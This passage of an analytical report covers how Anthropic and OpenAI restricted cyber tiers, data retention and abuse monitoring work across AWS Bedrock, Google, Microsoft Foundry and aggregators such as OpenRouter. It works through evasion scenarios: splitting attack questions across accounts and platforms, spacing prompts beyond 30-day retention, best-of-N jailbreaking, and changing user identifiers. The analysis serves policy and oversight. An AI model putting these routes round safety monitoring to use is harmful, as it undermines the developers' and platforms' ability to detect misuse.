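| Route | Who runs the model | July 2026 | Early December 2026 | How the customer turns a tier on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Available | All tiers | Assigns it to a workspace |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Not listed | All tiers | Links the AWS account, then turns on the tier |
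| Claude Platform on Google Cloud | Anthropic (inferred) | Not listed | All tiers | Links the project, then turns on the tier |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Available | All tiers | Deploys a Claude model, links the subscription, then turns on the tier |
| Google's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Google | Not available | All tiers | Links the project, turns on the tier, accepts a safety addendum and shares data with Anthropic |
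| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Not available | All tiers, only with a retention exemption | Links the AWS account, then turns on the tier |
| Coding tools and other apps built on Claude | Depends on the app | Some apps | Defense and Red Team, on participating apps | Follows a link from the app, then turns on the tier |

Getting access to Mythos takes longer than getting access to the other models. On third-party clouds, access starts about five business days after approval. A customer with a committed contract also has to fill in a form and accept a private offer in the cloud's marketplace before Anthropic provisions the model.

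Every tier includes Mythos and is available on Claude Platform on AWS, but Anthropic's November guide to that service doesn't list a Mythos model among those available. The guide may list only models on general sale, or it may have been out of date.

Anthropic's programme also reaches customers through companies that aren't cloud platforms. In June 2026, the coding tool Cursor let its enterprise customers apply for the programme and use the resulting access for one group of their staff, according to a copy of its documentation in Tech Dev Notes' *Cyber Safeguards* (2026). Anthropic doesn't offer Specialized Access through such apps.

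### A separate model, or a flag on the account?

A developer can build a restricted access tier in two ways. It can offer a separately named model, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6 Cyber, and let only approved accounts call it. Or it can flag approved accounts and loosen the safeguards whenever those accounts call an ordinary model, as Anthropic's older programme did for Opus and Sonnet.

When the restricted tier is a separate model, the platform has little extra to do, because cloud platforms already control which accounts can call which models. Customers can set the same kind of limit for their own staff. On Bedrock, for example, an administrator can write a permission that names the Claude models a person may use.

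An account flag is harder to preserve when a platform resells the model. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, programs that examine prompts and outputs and block some of them. Whoever runs the model has to look up the account's status for each request and choose the right classifier settings. This is simple when Anthropic runs the model and keeps the list of accounts with the flag, but when AWS runs it, AWS needs an up-to-date copy of the list and has to apply it correctly.

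The record for 2026 fits this account. In July the flag worked on Foundry, where Anthropic runs Claude, but not on Bedrock or Vertex AI, where the platform runs it. By then Bedrock had offered Mythos, a separate model, for three months. The comparison is imperfect, because Anthropic later attributed the limit on Bedrock to the missing human review, and Mythos had gone to a small group that Anthropic picked. I still expect a restricted tier to survive resale better as a separate model, if only because the platform has less to build.

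Mistakes with a separate model are also easier to find. If AWS opened GPT-5.6 Cyber to the wrong account, the usage and billing records would list that account's number with the restricted model's name, and OpenAI or AWS could check it against the list of approved customers. If a platform instead put a flag on the wrong account, the records would show an ordinary model. A missing flag does less harm, because the approved customer runs into blocks and complains.

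However, a developer that relies on separate models would need one for each group it wants to treat differently, such as incident responders and penetration testers. Since October Anthropic has combined the two methods. A customer needs permission to call Mythos, and the tier then determines which safeguards apply. Daybreak Blue falls between the two methods. It is the same GPT-5.6 Sol that anyone can buy on Bedrock, with different safeguards, but Amazon presents it as one of two specialised models. AWS may have turned a flag into a separate catalogue entry.

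### Gaps in the companies' own documentation

Suppose a penetration-testing firm has Red Team Access on its direct Anthropic account and wants to move to Claude Platform on AWS. Sign-up creates a new organisation, and Anthropic says the firm can't convert its existing one into it. The firm's keys, workspaces and console settings don't transfer. Approval doesn't carry over to a customer's other organisations either, so the ordinary safeguards apply until the firm links its AWS account to the approved organisation, which doesn't require a new application. This delays the firm's access but doesn't give access to unapproved customers.

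Permissions can apply more widely on a cloud platform than on Anthropic's own. In Anthropic's console, a tier applies only to the workspaces an administrator chooses, and never to the default one. In October 2026, approved access on Claude Platform on AWS and Foundry applied to every workspace. By December the customer had to turn the tier on, but this still applied it to a whole linked account. If the firm's testers share an AWS account with the team that runs its public chatbot, both may get the looser safeguards. Anthropic leaves it to customers to separate the tiers, and advises them to keep each one in its own workspace, role or cloud account.

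The tier doesn't automatically extend to every account in a group, at least under Anthropic's published procedure. The customer links each AWS account separately, and on Bedrock it must also turn the tier on for each new account. This is stricter than the first-time-use form, which can cover a whole group.

The rules on credentials differ sharply. In mid-2026, Microsoft allowed access to Mythos only through sign-ins with its identity service, Entra ID, and refused API keys. Anthropic requires customers in all three tiers to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will bar long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. AWS instructs Daybreak Red customers to generate a long-term API key. AWS may have reused its standard Bedrock instructions, and OpenAI may impose stricter terms on enrolled customers. But anyone who stole such a key could use one of OpenAI's most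 restricted models until the customer or AWS noticed.

### Gaps that may exist

The user limits may not work on cloud platforms. Anthropic's console counts the people in a workspace and cuts off access when there are too many. On Claude Platform on AWS, the customer controls membership through AWS's permission system, and Anthropic's console has no page for managing members. Anthropic could still enforce the 75-person limit by contract or by asking for a list of users, but its published instructions describe an automatic count only for its own console. Many people can also use a program that runs on a single AWS credential.

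Linking proves that a firm controls an account, but not that it owns it. An approved firm that manages a client's AWS account could probably create the role there and link the account as its own. Anthropic may compare the names on the account and the application. If it doesn't, the client would get the tier without review.

Whether Anthropic can withdraw a customer's access on its own depends on who runs the model. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can do this itself on Foundry and Claude Platform on AWS, but on Bedrock it depends on AWS. In October Anthropic warned Bedrock customers that changes to a tier can take some time to reach the account, but the warning was about turning a tier on. Neither company has published how long it takes to turn one off.

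AWS staff handle requests for access to Daybreak Red, so presumably AWS also has to end a customer's access when OpenAI withdraws approval. AWS's documentation gives no procedure or deadline for this. AWS can cut off a single customer, and the 2024 forum post about the Russian tax address describes it doing so. Anthropic's withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, after a government order, is weaker evidence that one customer's access can be ended, because closing a model is a different task from finding and closing one customer's accounts.

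A withdrawal might also miss some accounts. If Anthropic removes a firm from the programme, it can find the cloud accounts the firm linked, but a Bedrock account the firm never linked has no Anthropic organisation attached to it. The firm would need a new approval to use that account for Mythos. It could keep using the generally available models, though, unless Anthropic and AWS matched their records of the firm some other way.

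An approved firm could also build a tool on a restricted model and open it to end users whom neither the developer nor the platform has vetted. Under Anthropic's rules, approval by default covers only work on the firm's own code, products and infrastructure. The firm needs separate approval for each service it provides to clients, and it can lose its place in the programme if it serves them without that approval.

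The rules depend on how directly the customer can use the model. In a managed service, the firm's own staff use Claude and hand over finished work, such as a report or patched code. Anthropic was accepting applications for managed services in October. By December it also accepted some defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. It had not opened applications for products that let customers write their own prompts.

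*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes direct access as the riskiest case, because a malicious user can try to steer the model, while someone who receives only a suggested patch has much less to work with. Similarly, in Anthropic's own product Claude Security, Mythos 5 scans a customer's code, and the customer gets a list of findings but can't prompt the model.

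Under OpenAI's listing for Daybreak Red, eligibility depends instead on whether the customer has permission to test a system, so a consultant with a client's consent seems to qualify. OpenAI's licence or enrolment terms may also limit who can receive the results.

Both sets of rules are promises by the customer. On Foundry, Anthropic might notice that a firm approved for internal work was sending prompts about dozens of unrelated companies' systems. On Bedrock, Anthropic can't read the prompts, and a stranger's request through the firm's tool arrives with the same AWS credentials as one from the firm's own testers.

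## Who can see misuse after the customer is admitted?

The penetration-testing firm in the last example passed one of the strictest checks any Claude customer faces, but it did so before using the restricted model. If one of its testers later plans a real break-in, or someone steals its credentials, the passport and registration number on file are useful only if somebody notices the misuse. That requires a company that can read the prompts, or at least scan them with software, and find out whose account sent them.

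Examining prompts one at a time is often not enough to detect misuse. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. A network engineer might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for an attack.

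Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a cruder method called best-of-N jailbreaking, in which the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. Hundreds of variations seen together are hard to mistake for anything but an attack, even though any one of them may look like an odd question. Attackers can also spread espionage and extortion campaigns over many requests and accounts.

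To find patterns of misuse, a company has to compare requests over time, so someone must store them. But many business customers had come to expect zero data retention, which means nobody stores prompts or outputs after answering the request. In 2026, the rules on Amazon Bedrock changed twice in three months because of this conflict.

### The data-sharing dispute on Bedrock

Before June 2026, companies that used Claude on Bedrock had a guarantee that their prompts stayed inside AWS and that Anthropic never saw them. According to InfoQ, Bedrock passed companies' procurement and legal reviews because of this guarantee.

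Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June with different rules. Anthropic had created a category, Covered Models, for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, and it required their prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days on every platform. In its launch post, AWS told customers that they had to opt in to sharing their data with Anthropic before they could use Fable 5, that Anthropic required human review, and that the data would leave AWS's security boundary. The rules for older Claude models did not change.

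Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, argued in a post for Securosis that AWS had given up its neutral position between customers and model developers, which was the main reason to buy Claude through Bedrock. Companies in regulated industries would have to amend their data-protection contracts and add Anthropic to the list of firms that process their data. European companies also had to consider the CLOUD Act, a US law that can compel US companies to hand over data. InfoQ quoted a commenter with health data who had signed the agreement required by US health-privacy law with AWS, but had no such agreement with Anthropic that covered Bedrock.

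Farris was just as critical of how AWS introduced the change. Security teams had no warning. A single call to the newer Bedrock endpoint could change the setting for a whole account. AWS recorded that call under a different source from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a company's existing alerts could miss it. An AWS control let companies forbid sharing across all their accounts, but Farris said AWS hadn't published the guidance on it when the models launched.

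The two companies also disagreed about where the data went. AWS said the data left its boundary, while Anthropic's support article said that on Bedrock it stayed in AWS. Farris suggested that both could be right if Anthropic's software and reviewers examined the data where AWS stored it.

The first period of sharing lasted three days. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models from all customers because of a US government order. AWS's documentation on 16 June still listed sharing as the only permitted setting for them. AWS had added a setting called aws_review by 1 September, when it announced Fable 5.1. Under this setting, AWS would keep the data for up to 30 days, Amazon's own staff would do the human review, and Anthropic would receive none of the content. By November, the same rule covered Fable 5.

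AWS gave no reason for the change in that announcement or in its revised documentation. Customers' objections are the most likely explanation, because the new rule removed the part they disliked most, Anthropic's access, and kept the retention and human review that Anthropic wanted. The companies may instead have disagreed about the design from the start, and AWS eventually built what Anthropic's article described. Either way, Anthropic gave up the ability to see how Bedrock customers used its most capable generally available models.

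### How a customer's settings decide which models it can call

AWS lets customers choose how much retention they will accept. As of late November 2026 there were four modes, from the least permissive to the most:

- **none**: AWS stores nothing and shares nothing.
- **default**: the model's own policy applies. AWS may store data to detect abuse, but the developer doesn't receive it.
- **aws_review**: AWS may keep prompts and outputs, and its staff may read them if the developer requires human review.
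- **provider_data_share**: the customer also permits AWS to share its data with the developer. AWS now calls this mode "legacy" and shares nothing under it.

Each model has a minimum mode, and customers can call the model only if their own setting is at that level or higher. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 need at least aws_review. If a customer's setting is none or default, the newer endpoint lists these models as unavailable and the older one returns an error. AWS doesn't raise the setting for the customer.

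A customer can set the mode for its whole account in one AWS region, or for a single project on the newer endpoint. A project's setting takes precedence unless it is "inherit", in which case the project follows the account. If a bank sets its account to "none" and one research project to "aws_review", the research team can use Fable 5.2 and everyone else in the bank gets an error.

The mode only permits AWS to store data, so if the research team also calls Opus 4.8, an older model with no retention requirement, AWS still stores nothing from those calls. The bank can enforce its choice with an organisation-wide rule, such as one that accepts storage for abuse detection but forbids any mode that allows human review.

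Customers who agreed to share data in June don't have to do anything, because provider_data_share ranks above aws_review and so satisfies the new requirement. AWS still recommends switching to aws_review. Customers who don't switch leave AWS with permission to share their data, which it could presumably use if it resumed sharing. Farris complained in June that AWS didn't explain how customers would find out if a model they already used changed its retention rules.

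### What each platform keeps

For Fable on Bedrock, AWS keeps all traffic and later runs automated checks on it. Its staff may read whatever a classifier flags. According to the abuse detection guide AWS had published by early November, AWS may email questions to the account's contact address if it finds a possible violation, and may suspend a customer that doesn't reply. AWS therefore has both the prompts and the account details, although the details may be only a card and a billing address. The guide doesn't mention reporting anything to the developer.

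In early December, Anthropic still cited the lack of human review on Bedrock as its reason for limiting its cyber programme there. That is hard to reconcile with AWS's account, because AWS had been describing human review by its own staff for three months. Anthropic may have meant review by its own people, or review of the particular warnings its cyber safeguards produce. Neither company has explained the difference, so outsiders can't tell how much human review takes place on Bedrock.

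For OpenAI's proprietary models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, for up to 30 days, and examines it with automated systems. Eligible customers can ask AWS to store nothing. This is better for confidentiality, but a classifier selects what to keep by evaluating one request at a time. If the first of Houze's two questions looks innocent, AWS has already discarded it when the second arrives. For older Claude models such as Opus 4.8, AWS has no stored prompts to compare.

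Google runs Claude on its Agent Platform, but Anthropic kept its access for longer there. As of 25 August 2026, Google Cloud retained Fable 5 and Mythos 5 prompts and responses for up to 30 days and required customers to share them with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. If a model requires sharing, Google Cloud rejects requests from any customer that hasn't named the developer in its data-sharing setting. In early December, Anthropic still told members of its cyber programme to turn this setting on. Anthropic says retained data stays within Google's cloud, so Anthropic may be reading the data there, as Farris suggested it did on Bedrock.

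On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs Claude and does its own monitoring. Microsoft knows which company signed the enterprise agreement, and Anthropic sees what that company's account does, so linking a company to its activity may require them to cooperate. Customers set data retention for each Azure subscription, and a company with zero data retention has to create a separate subscription to use Covered Models.

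Some customers wouldn't accept this either. A practitioner quoted by InfoQ (2026) said that a big Dutch bank did not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry. The discussion was about Anthropic's role as an independent data processor and the lack of a European processing zone. Microsoft also objected to the retention rule in June, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*.

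Microsoft itself monitors the use of OpenAI's models on Azure. It says its systems and staff analyse prompts and outputs for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a breach of its rules. Customers that Microsoft manages directly can apply to have this monitoring modified.

The table compares what each route keeps for abuse monitoring under its ordinary terms. Some customers have exemptions.

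| Model and route | What is kept | Who can examine it later | Does the developer get the content? | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable on Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS's systems, and its staff if flagged | No | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Nothing | Nobody | No | November 2026 |
| OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS's automated systems | No | November 2026 |
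| Claude Fable 5 on Google's Agent Platform | All traffic, up to 30 days | Anthropic, through required sharing | Yes | August 2026 |
| Claude Fable on Foundry, on Claude Platform on AWS or bought directly | All traffic for 30 days; flagged content for up to two years | Anthropic's systems, and approved staff if flagged | Yes | October to December 2026 |
| OpenAI's models bought directly | Logs of most use, up to 30 days | OpenAI | Yes | November 2026 |

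Where Anthropic holds the data, its staff cannot read conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones, and each time they do, the access is recorded in a log they cannot alter.

### Can the customer keep the data?

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a way to look for patterns across requests without their staff reading customers' prompts. With both methods, the customer keeps control of the stored data and software searches it.

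OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), customers can keep the data on their own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing an option to store it on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems compare related interactions. When they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that disagrees can show OpenAI the relevant content.

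Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and Anthropic supplies automated monitoring. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the software examines a rolling window of traffic for signs of stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons. Alerts go straight to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

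Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank already has people who do similar work and are cleared to read confidential material. A smaller company may have nobody to look at an alert that arrives on a Saturday night.

The biggest difference between the two systems is what the developer learns. OpenAI learns when an account triggers, for example, a severe cybersecurity alert, and can suspend the account. Anthropic's announcement says that its system requires no review by Anthropic employees, but not whether the company receives any signal. If it doesn't, the system can help an honest customer catch a thief or a rogue employee, but would only warn a dishonest customer that its misuse had been detected.

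Anthropic may have other ways to deal with that customer. It decides who is eligible, and the organisations that helped design the system included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Anthropic's general documentation, *API and data retention*, also says that the company may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even when a customer has zero data retention. It doesn't explain how that rule fits with a system in which the customer holds the data.

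### How far the two systems have rolled out

OpenAI planned to begin rolling out Private Safety Processing and publish a technical paper in September. By 23 November, it had added Private Safety Processing to its API documentation, with a guide for customers who store the data themselves and a reference to the paper. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention and have to set up their own storage. OpenAI hasn't said how many have done so.

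OpenAI has also kept two alternatives for cases where it limits a customer's zero-retention approval on particular models. Under the first, OpenAI stores encrypted logs that its staff don't read unless the law requires it. Under the second, called Safety Retention, it can keep flagged content and have people read it, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must notify the customer in writing before using either. These rules apply to OpenAI's own API. AWS's guide to abuse detection describes AWS's own monitoring of OpenAI's models and doesn't mention Private Safety Processing.

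Anthropic's system was not as far along. It was meant to become broadly available in the autumn, but on 2 December Anthropic still described general availability as in the future. Two days later, its API documentation listed the system as an arrangement for eligible organisations, and the feature tables covered only Anthropic's direct API. Customer-held keys and storage on Bedrock were still at the planning stage in early November.

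Eligible customers have been using Fable with zero data retention, which AWS offered them for internal use until 31 December 2026. After that, AWS planned to keep all their traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. Anthropic argues that nobody can find sophisticated misuse without stored data. If so, such misuse has been undetectable since September among some of the largest users of its most capable public model. These customers are probably less likely than most to attack anyone on purpose, but a thief with a bank's credentials could use the same exemption.

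### Patterns against confidentiality

Developers have a strong technical case for keeping some data, and both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted it despite the inconvenience. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected its retention rule to be unpopular and to pose real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

The case for Anthropic's particular rule is weaker. Anthropic says it has seen substantial evidence of attempted misuse, from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, but it doesn't say in its announcement how many attacks the stored data helped it find. Help Net Security pointed out that it also doesn't explain why 30 days is the right period. An attacker who knows the limit can space out prompts so that they are never stored together. If someone asks about a software flaw on 1 September and about remote access on 15 October, the first prompt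 will have been deleted before the second is sent, unless it was flagged.

Regulated customers objected to outsiders reading their material, but mostly not to monitoring itself. Banks already watch their employees for misconduct, and those that worked with Anthropic wanted help doing the same for AI agents. Outside access is a problem because a law firm's prompts may contain privileged advice, and a drug company's may contain safety reports that only certain staff are allowed to see. A promise that Anthropic won't train on the data doesn't solve the problem for these customers, because the breach may occur as soon as an unauthorised person reads it.

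Storage under the customer's control addresses much of this objection and still lets software look for patterns within one organisation. It works less well for patterns that span several organisations. If three companies each hold a third of the evidence under their own keys, a system that searches each company's data separately may find nothing. Anthropic says its detection works across accounts, but it hasn't said whether that includes accounts belonging to different customers.

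### One group with three accounts

Suppose an extortion group wants to break into a shipping company. It registers three small software firms and opens an account for each. One firm uses Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock, the second uses it on Foundry under an enterprise agreement, and the third buys it directly from Anthropic. None of the firms has an exemption from data retention.

The Bedrock account asks which versions of the shipping company's firewall have known weaknesses. A week later, the Foundry account asks how administrators usually set up remote access through that firewall, and the direct account asks what a common security product records when somebody creates an administrator account. Each prompt mentions the shipping company, but none is alarming enough for Fable's safeguards to block.

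| Company | What it knows about the account holders | Which prompts it can examine | What it could detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | The first firm's email, payment method and billing address | The question about weaknesses | One ordinary-looking question, or a pattern if the firm asks more |
| Microsoft | The second firm's name, contract and billing country | None, since Anthropic runs the model | Unusual billing or levels of use |
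| Anthropic | The third firm's contact and payment details, plus the second's Azure subscription | The questions about remote access and the security product | A link between the two, if its software compares them across customers |

Anthropic has the best chance of spotting the misuse. Its systems might detect that two apparently unrelated customers are asking about the same shipping company's defences. But it can't see the question about weaknesses, which would make the other two look much worse. AWS has that question but no reason to worry about it. Even if AWS became suspicious, its rules would stop it from sharing the prompt with Anthropic.

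Small changes in how the group buys access can greatly change who can examine its questions and what is kept. If the first firm had used Google's Agent Platform under the August rules, instead of Bedrock, Anthropic could have examined all three questions. If it had stayed on Bedrock but used Opus 4.8, AWS would have kept nothing. With one of OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock, AWS would have kept a question only if a classifier flagged it.

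The group could also steal credentials from a bank that uses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. If it sent all three questions through the bank's account, the monitoring software might connect them and alert the bank, which could tell that none of its employees had a work reason to ask them. The bank would have no more evidence than AWS did if the group sent only one question through the account.

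## What do API aggregators check, and what do they pass on?

The extortion group in the last example registered three firms to open its three accounts. It might have needed little more than an email address and $5 to send the same questions through an aggregator.

OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 31 August, require a new customer to be at least 18 and to give accurate contact details, such as an email address. The customer buys credits in advance, from $5 to $25,000 at a time. OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists major credit cards, the Chinese payment service AliPay, and USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, as ways to pay. Neither page mentions asking ordinary customers for an identity document, a company registration number or a statement of purpose.

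A card payment at least leads to a bank that knows the cardholder. A customer who pays in USDC uses a crypto wallet, which may have no name attached, and only has to promise that the money doesn't come from crime. OpenAI refuses payment methods from outside its supported countries, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, so payment gives it a rough check on location. An aggregator that accepts cryptocurrency loses that check for customers who pay that way.

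A seller's customer checks hardly matter for most of OpenRouter's paid traffic. About 70% of its paid tokens in October 2026 went to open-weight models, according to a company notice reposted in Releasebot's *OpenRouter Release Notes* (2026). Anyone can download those models and avoid the checks by running them on rented servers. The checks matter for the other 30% or so, which includes Claude and OpenAI's proprietary models.

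OpenRouter can later make reasonable requests for more information to confirm that a customer follows a developer's terms, and a customer that doesn't supply it promptly may lose access. OpenRouter's own terms also forbid false identities and the resale of API access. They allow customers to build OpenRouter into their own products, so OpenRouter has to make the same fine distinction between an app and a reseller that Anthropic makes on Bedrock. The customer has to read each developer's terms, decide whether it qualifies, and make sure its own users comply.

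OpenRouter's ordinary terms require customers to get approval for their purpose only if they want to deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. They must apply in writing, and OpenRouter often decides within five business days. Because the review depends on customers applying, it would cover honest researchers but miss the extortion group.

### Which country is the customer in?

Some developers exclude users based on their country or the organisation they act for. OpenRouter forbids these users from reaching those developers' models through its service, including with a VPN. It also tries to tell the developer which country each API request came from, but warns that it can't always get this right and accepts no responsibility for mistakes.

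A country label wouldn't reveal that the Dublin start-up's ultimate owner is in Shenzhen. The start-up's requests would be correctly labelled "Ireland", even though Anthropic's rule bars it. OpenRouter could ask about its owners under the clause on developers' terms, but would first need a reason to do so.

The coding tool Cursor includes access to several developers' models. Its *Regions* explains that it hides models whose developers don't serve the user's region. Cursor determines the region from the user's network address, according to a reply in *Why am I being informed that the model is unavailable*, a 2026 thread on its support forum. The user in the thread was apparently in Japan and couldn't get OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, though both companies support Japan. The reply suggested that a VPN might be routing the traffic through a restricted country such as China. Presumably, a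 user in China with a Japanese VPN address would see the models.

Cursor suggests that users bring their own key from a developer that serves their region. It warns that calls may still fail if the developer blocks them, so bringing a key doesn't necessarily get around a regional limit.

### A string instead of a name

A developer that receives requests under an aggregator's key also sees the aggregator as the payer, since companies that run models for OpenRouter send it one invoice a month. Some developers want to distinguish between the people using that account, and OpenRouter lets them do so without naming those people.

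Suppose the firm with the contract-summarising app now buys Claude through OpenRouter. It can attach an identifier for each end user to its requests, such as "customer_abc123" for the paralegal. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, if the company running the model requires a user identity, OpenRouter computes a hash using the identifier and sends that instead. A hash is a string computed from other text, and the same text always gives the same string, but the string doesn't reveal the text.

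If the firm sends no identifier, all its users share one identity. Blocking one of them can then cut off the whole firm, so the firm has its own reason to tell them apart. OpenAI asks its direct customers for a similar identifier for each user. Its *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* tells them to hash the user's username or email address before sending it, or to use a session number for people who haven't logged in.

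With a stable identifier, a developer can block one user without affecting the others. If it stores that user's requests, it can also connect them over time and notice hundreds of variations on one forbidden prompt. But the identifier doesn't tell the developer the paralegal's name, or even the firm's, or whether the same person has another account elsewhere.

A company that already has someone's email address can still hash it and look for a match among the identifiers it receives, but this works only if the company knows exactly how the customer computed the hash. OpenRouter's extra hashing probably prevents this matching.

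The bigger weakness is that the customer chooses the identifier. OpenRouter advises against random strings that change between requests, but its guide describes no check for them. A dishonest customer could send a new one with each request. OpenRouter hasn't published whether the developer can tell that two hashed identities belong to the same customer. If it can't, one attacker would look like many unrelated people who each asked one question.

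Organisations can also register their end users' identifiers with OpenRouter. Registration records only the identifier string and no information about the person. If the organisation later deactivates an identifier, requests that carry it still go through.

A developer that finds abuse can report the account to OpenRouter through a dedicated API. OpenRouter can then look up the customer's contact and payment details and suspend the account. By default, OpenRouter records each request's time, model and token count, but not the prompt, so it would depend on the developer for evidence of what the customer did. OpenRouter's terms require a suspended customer to take the matter up with the developer, even though the developer may know the customer only as a hash.

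Other intermediaries collect user identities for the customer's benefit. Cloudflare sells a gateway through which companies send requests to models, and in August 2026 it described a feature that tracks each user's spending. A company can label requests with user identifiers or make its staff log in. The software flags a session if it costs more than both a limit the company sets and that user's normal level, which Cloudflare calculates from the last 30 days. This could reveal a stolen credential to the company, but it doesn't give the model's developer the user's name.

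### Bring a key to prove who you are

When an aggregator passes OpenAI's organisation verification, OpenAI still does not know who the aggregator's customers are. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, Forrester expected one purpose of the check to be matching real identities to prompts that get past the safeguards. OpenAI cannot do this for customers who share an aggregator's account unless the aggregator helps.

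For some models, OpenRouter required customers to use their own OpenAI key. In June 2025, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *OpenAI dropped the price of o3 by 80%* (mfiguiere, 2025) described trying to use OpenAI's o3 model with OpenRouter credits. OpenRouter replied that OpenAI required customers to bring their own key. The commenter put $20 into an OpenAI account and used its key in a coding tool, but OpenAI refused the request until the organisation was verified. In December 2025, OpenRouter's page for o3-pro (2025) still listed the customer's own key as a requirement.

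In July 2025, a Cursor user described completing the same process in *Extensions that do o3 via OpenAI API key?*, a thread on Cursor's forum. After adding an OpenAI key, the user learned that o3 couldn't stream answers to an unverified organisation. They then completed OpenAI's verification, which they called relatively easy, and o3 worked in Cursor. OpenAI had checked its own account holder, and the result applied wherever that person used the key.

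Identity may not have been the only reason for the rule. Syncfusion (2026), a software company, told its customers in March that using o3 through OpenRouter required a key from an OpenAI account at "Tier 3" or above. That generally meant the account had paid at least $100 and made its first payment at least seven days earlier. Requiring a spending history discourages throwaway accounts but doesn't identify anyone. Identity checks and spending requirements both have to apply to the customer's own OpenAI account, so a key from that account can satisfy both.

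It's unclear whether the rule for o3 still applies. OpenRouter's August 2026 guide to the model tells customers to send an OpenRouter key with each request, but customers who have stored an OpenAI key with OpenRouter do that too.

Customers pay little extra to use their own model-provider keys through OpenRouter. OpenRouter charges pay-as-you-go customers no fee on the first $25,000 of this use each month, measured at list prices, and 5% on anything above that. It accepts keys for more than 60 companies that run models.

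But OpenRouter doesn't always use the key a customer supplies. According to OpenRouter's *BYOK*, as of June 2026, OpenRouter by default uses its own accounts when the customer's keys fail. If a customer has keys for Bedrock, Vertex AI and Anthropic, OpenRouter tries those three first and then its own accounts with the same three providers. The customer can turn this fallback off.

OpenRouter's default of using its own account when a customer's key fails is sensible if the key has hit a rate limit, but a revoked key also fails. If Anthropic closed a customer's account, the customer's next request might therefore reach Claude under OpenRouter's account, unless Anthropic or OpenRouter recognised the customer some other way. This shouldn't happen with a model that OpenRouter offers only to customers with their own keys.

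A user's "own key" can also come from another aggregator. Raycast, a desktop app, accepts keys from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and OpenRouter, according to Raycast's *Bring Your Own Key*. A user with an OpenAI key has passed whatever checks OpenAI made, but one with an OpenRouter key may have passed only OpenRouter's.

### Can an aggregator carry a restricted tier?

Some apps, such as Cursor, have been able to pass on access to Anthropic's cyber programme because Anthropic, rather than the app, judges whether a customer is a genuine security team. OpenRouter's terms describe no similar arrangement for restricted cyber tiers.

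According to Anthropic's *Covered models*, the company also lets certain products built on Claude offer zero data retention on Fable to their own eligible business customers, under agreed terms. Real-time safeguards still apply to this traffic.

OpenAI's strictest tier would be hard for an ordinary aggregator to offer. Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* reported that from 1 September 2026, members of Trusted Access for Cyber would have to log in with a physical security device to use OpenAI's most advanced cyber models. Forrester warned that customers couldn't then fully automate API use, and aggregators depend on automated calls with stored keys. But the rule may not apply on every route, since AWS tells Daybreak Red customers to use a long-term API key.

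An approved customer could also accidentally make its tier accessible through an aggregator. OpenRouter accepts AWS credentials, and its sample permission allows calls to every Bedrock model available to the account, although OpenRouter recommends a separate identity with limited permissions. If a security firm gave OpenRouter the credentials for an AWS account with one of Anthropic's cyber tiers turned on, its requests through OpenRouter would probably run with the looser safeguards too. Anyone who obtained the firm's OpenRouter key could then make the same kind of requests, unless the firm had restricted which OpenRouter keys could use its AWS credentials.

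### An aggregator that buys from a cloud

OpenRouter has what it calls shared capacity on Bedrock and Vertex AI, and directly with Anthropic. A customer who pays with OpenRouter credits can therefore reach Claude through two sellers, first OpenRouter and then the cloud platform.

Suppose the contract-summarising firm does this and OpenRouter sends the paralegal's lease to Bedrock. OpenRouter signs the request with its own AWS credentials, AWS runs Claude and charges OpenRouter, and OpenRouter deducts the cost from the firm's credits. The firm never opens an AWS account or sees the first-time-use form. If anyone filled in that form, OpenRouter did so on behalf of all the customers whose requests it would send to Bedrock.

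The table shows which agreements apply and what each company could tell an investigator. OpenRouter openly names Bedrock in its documentation, so it presumably has Anthropic's approval to resell Claude through Bedrock. OpenRouter and Anthropic may also have agreed on checks they haven't published.

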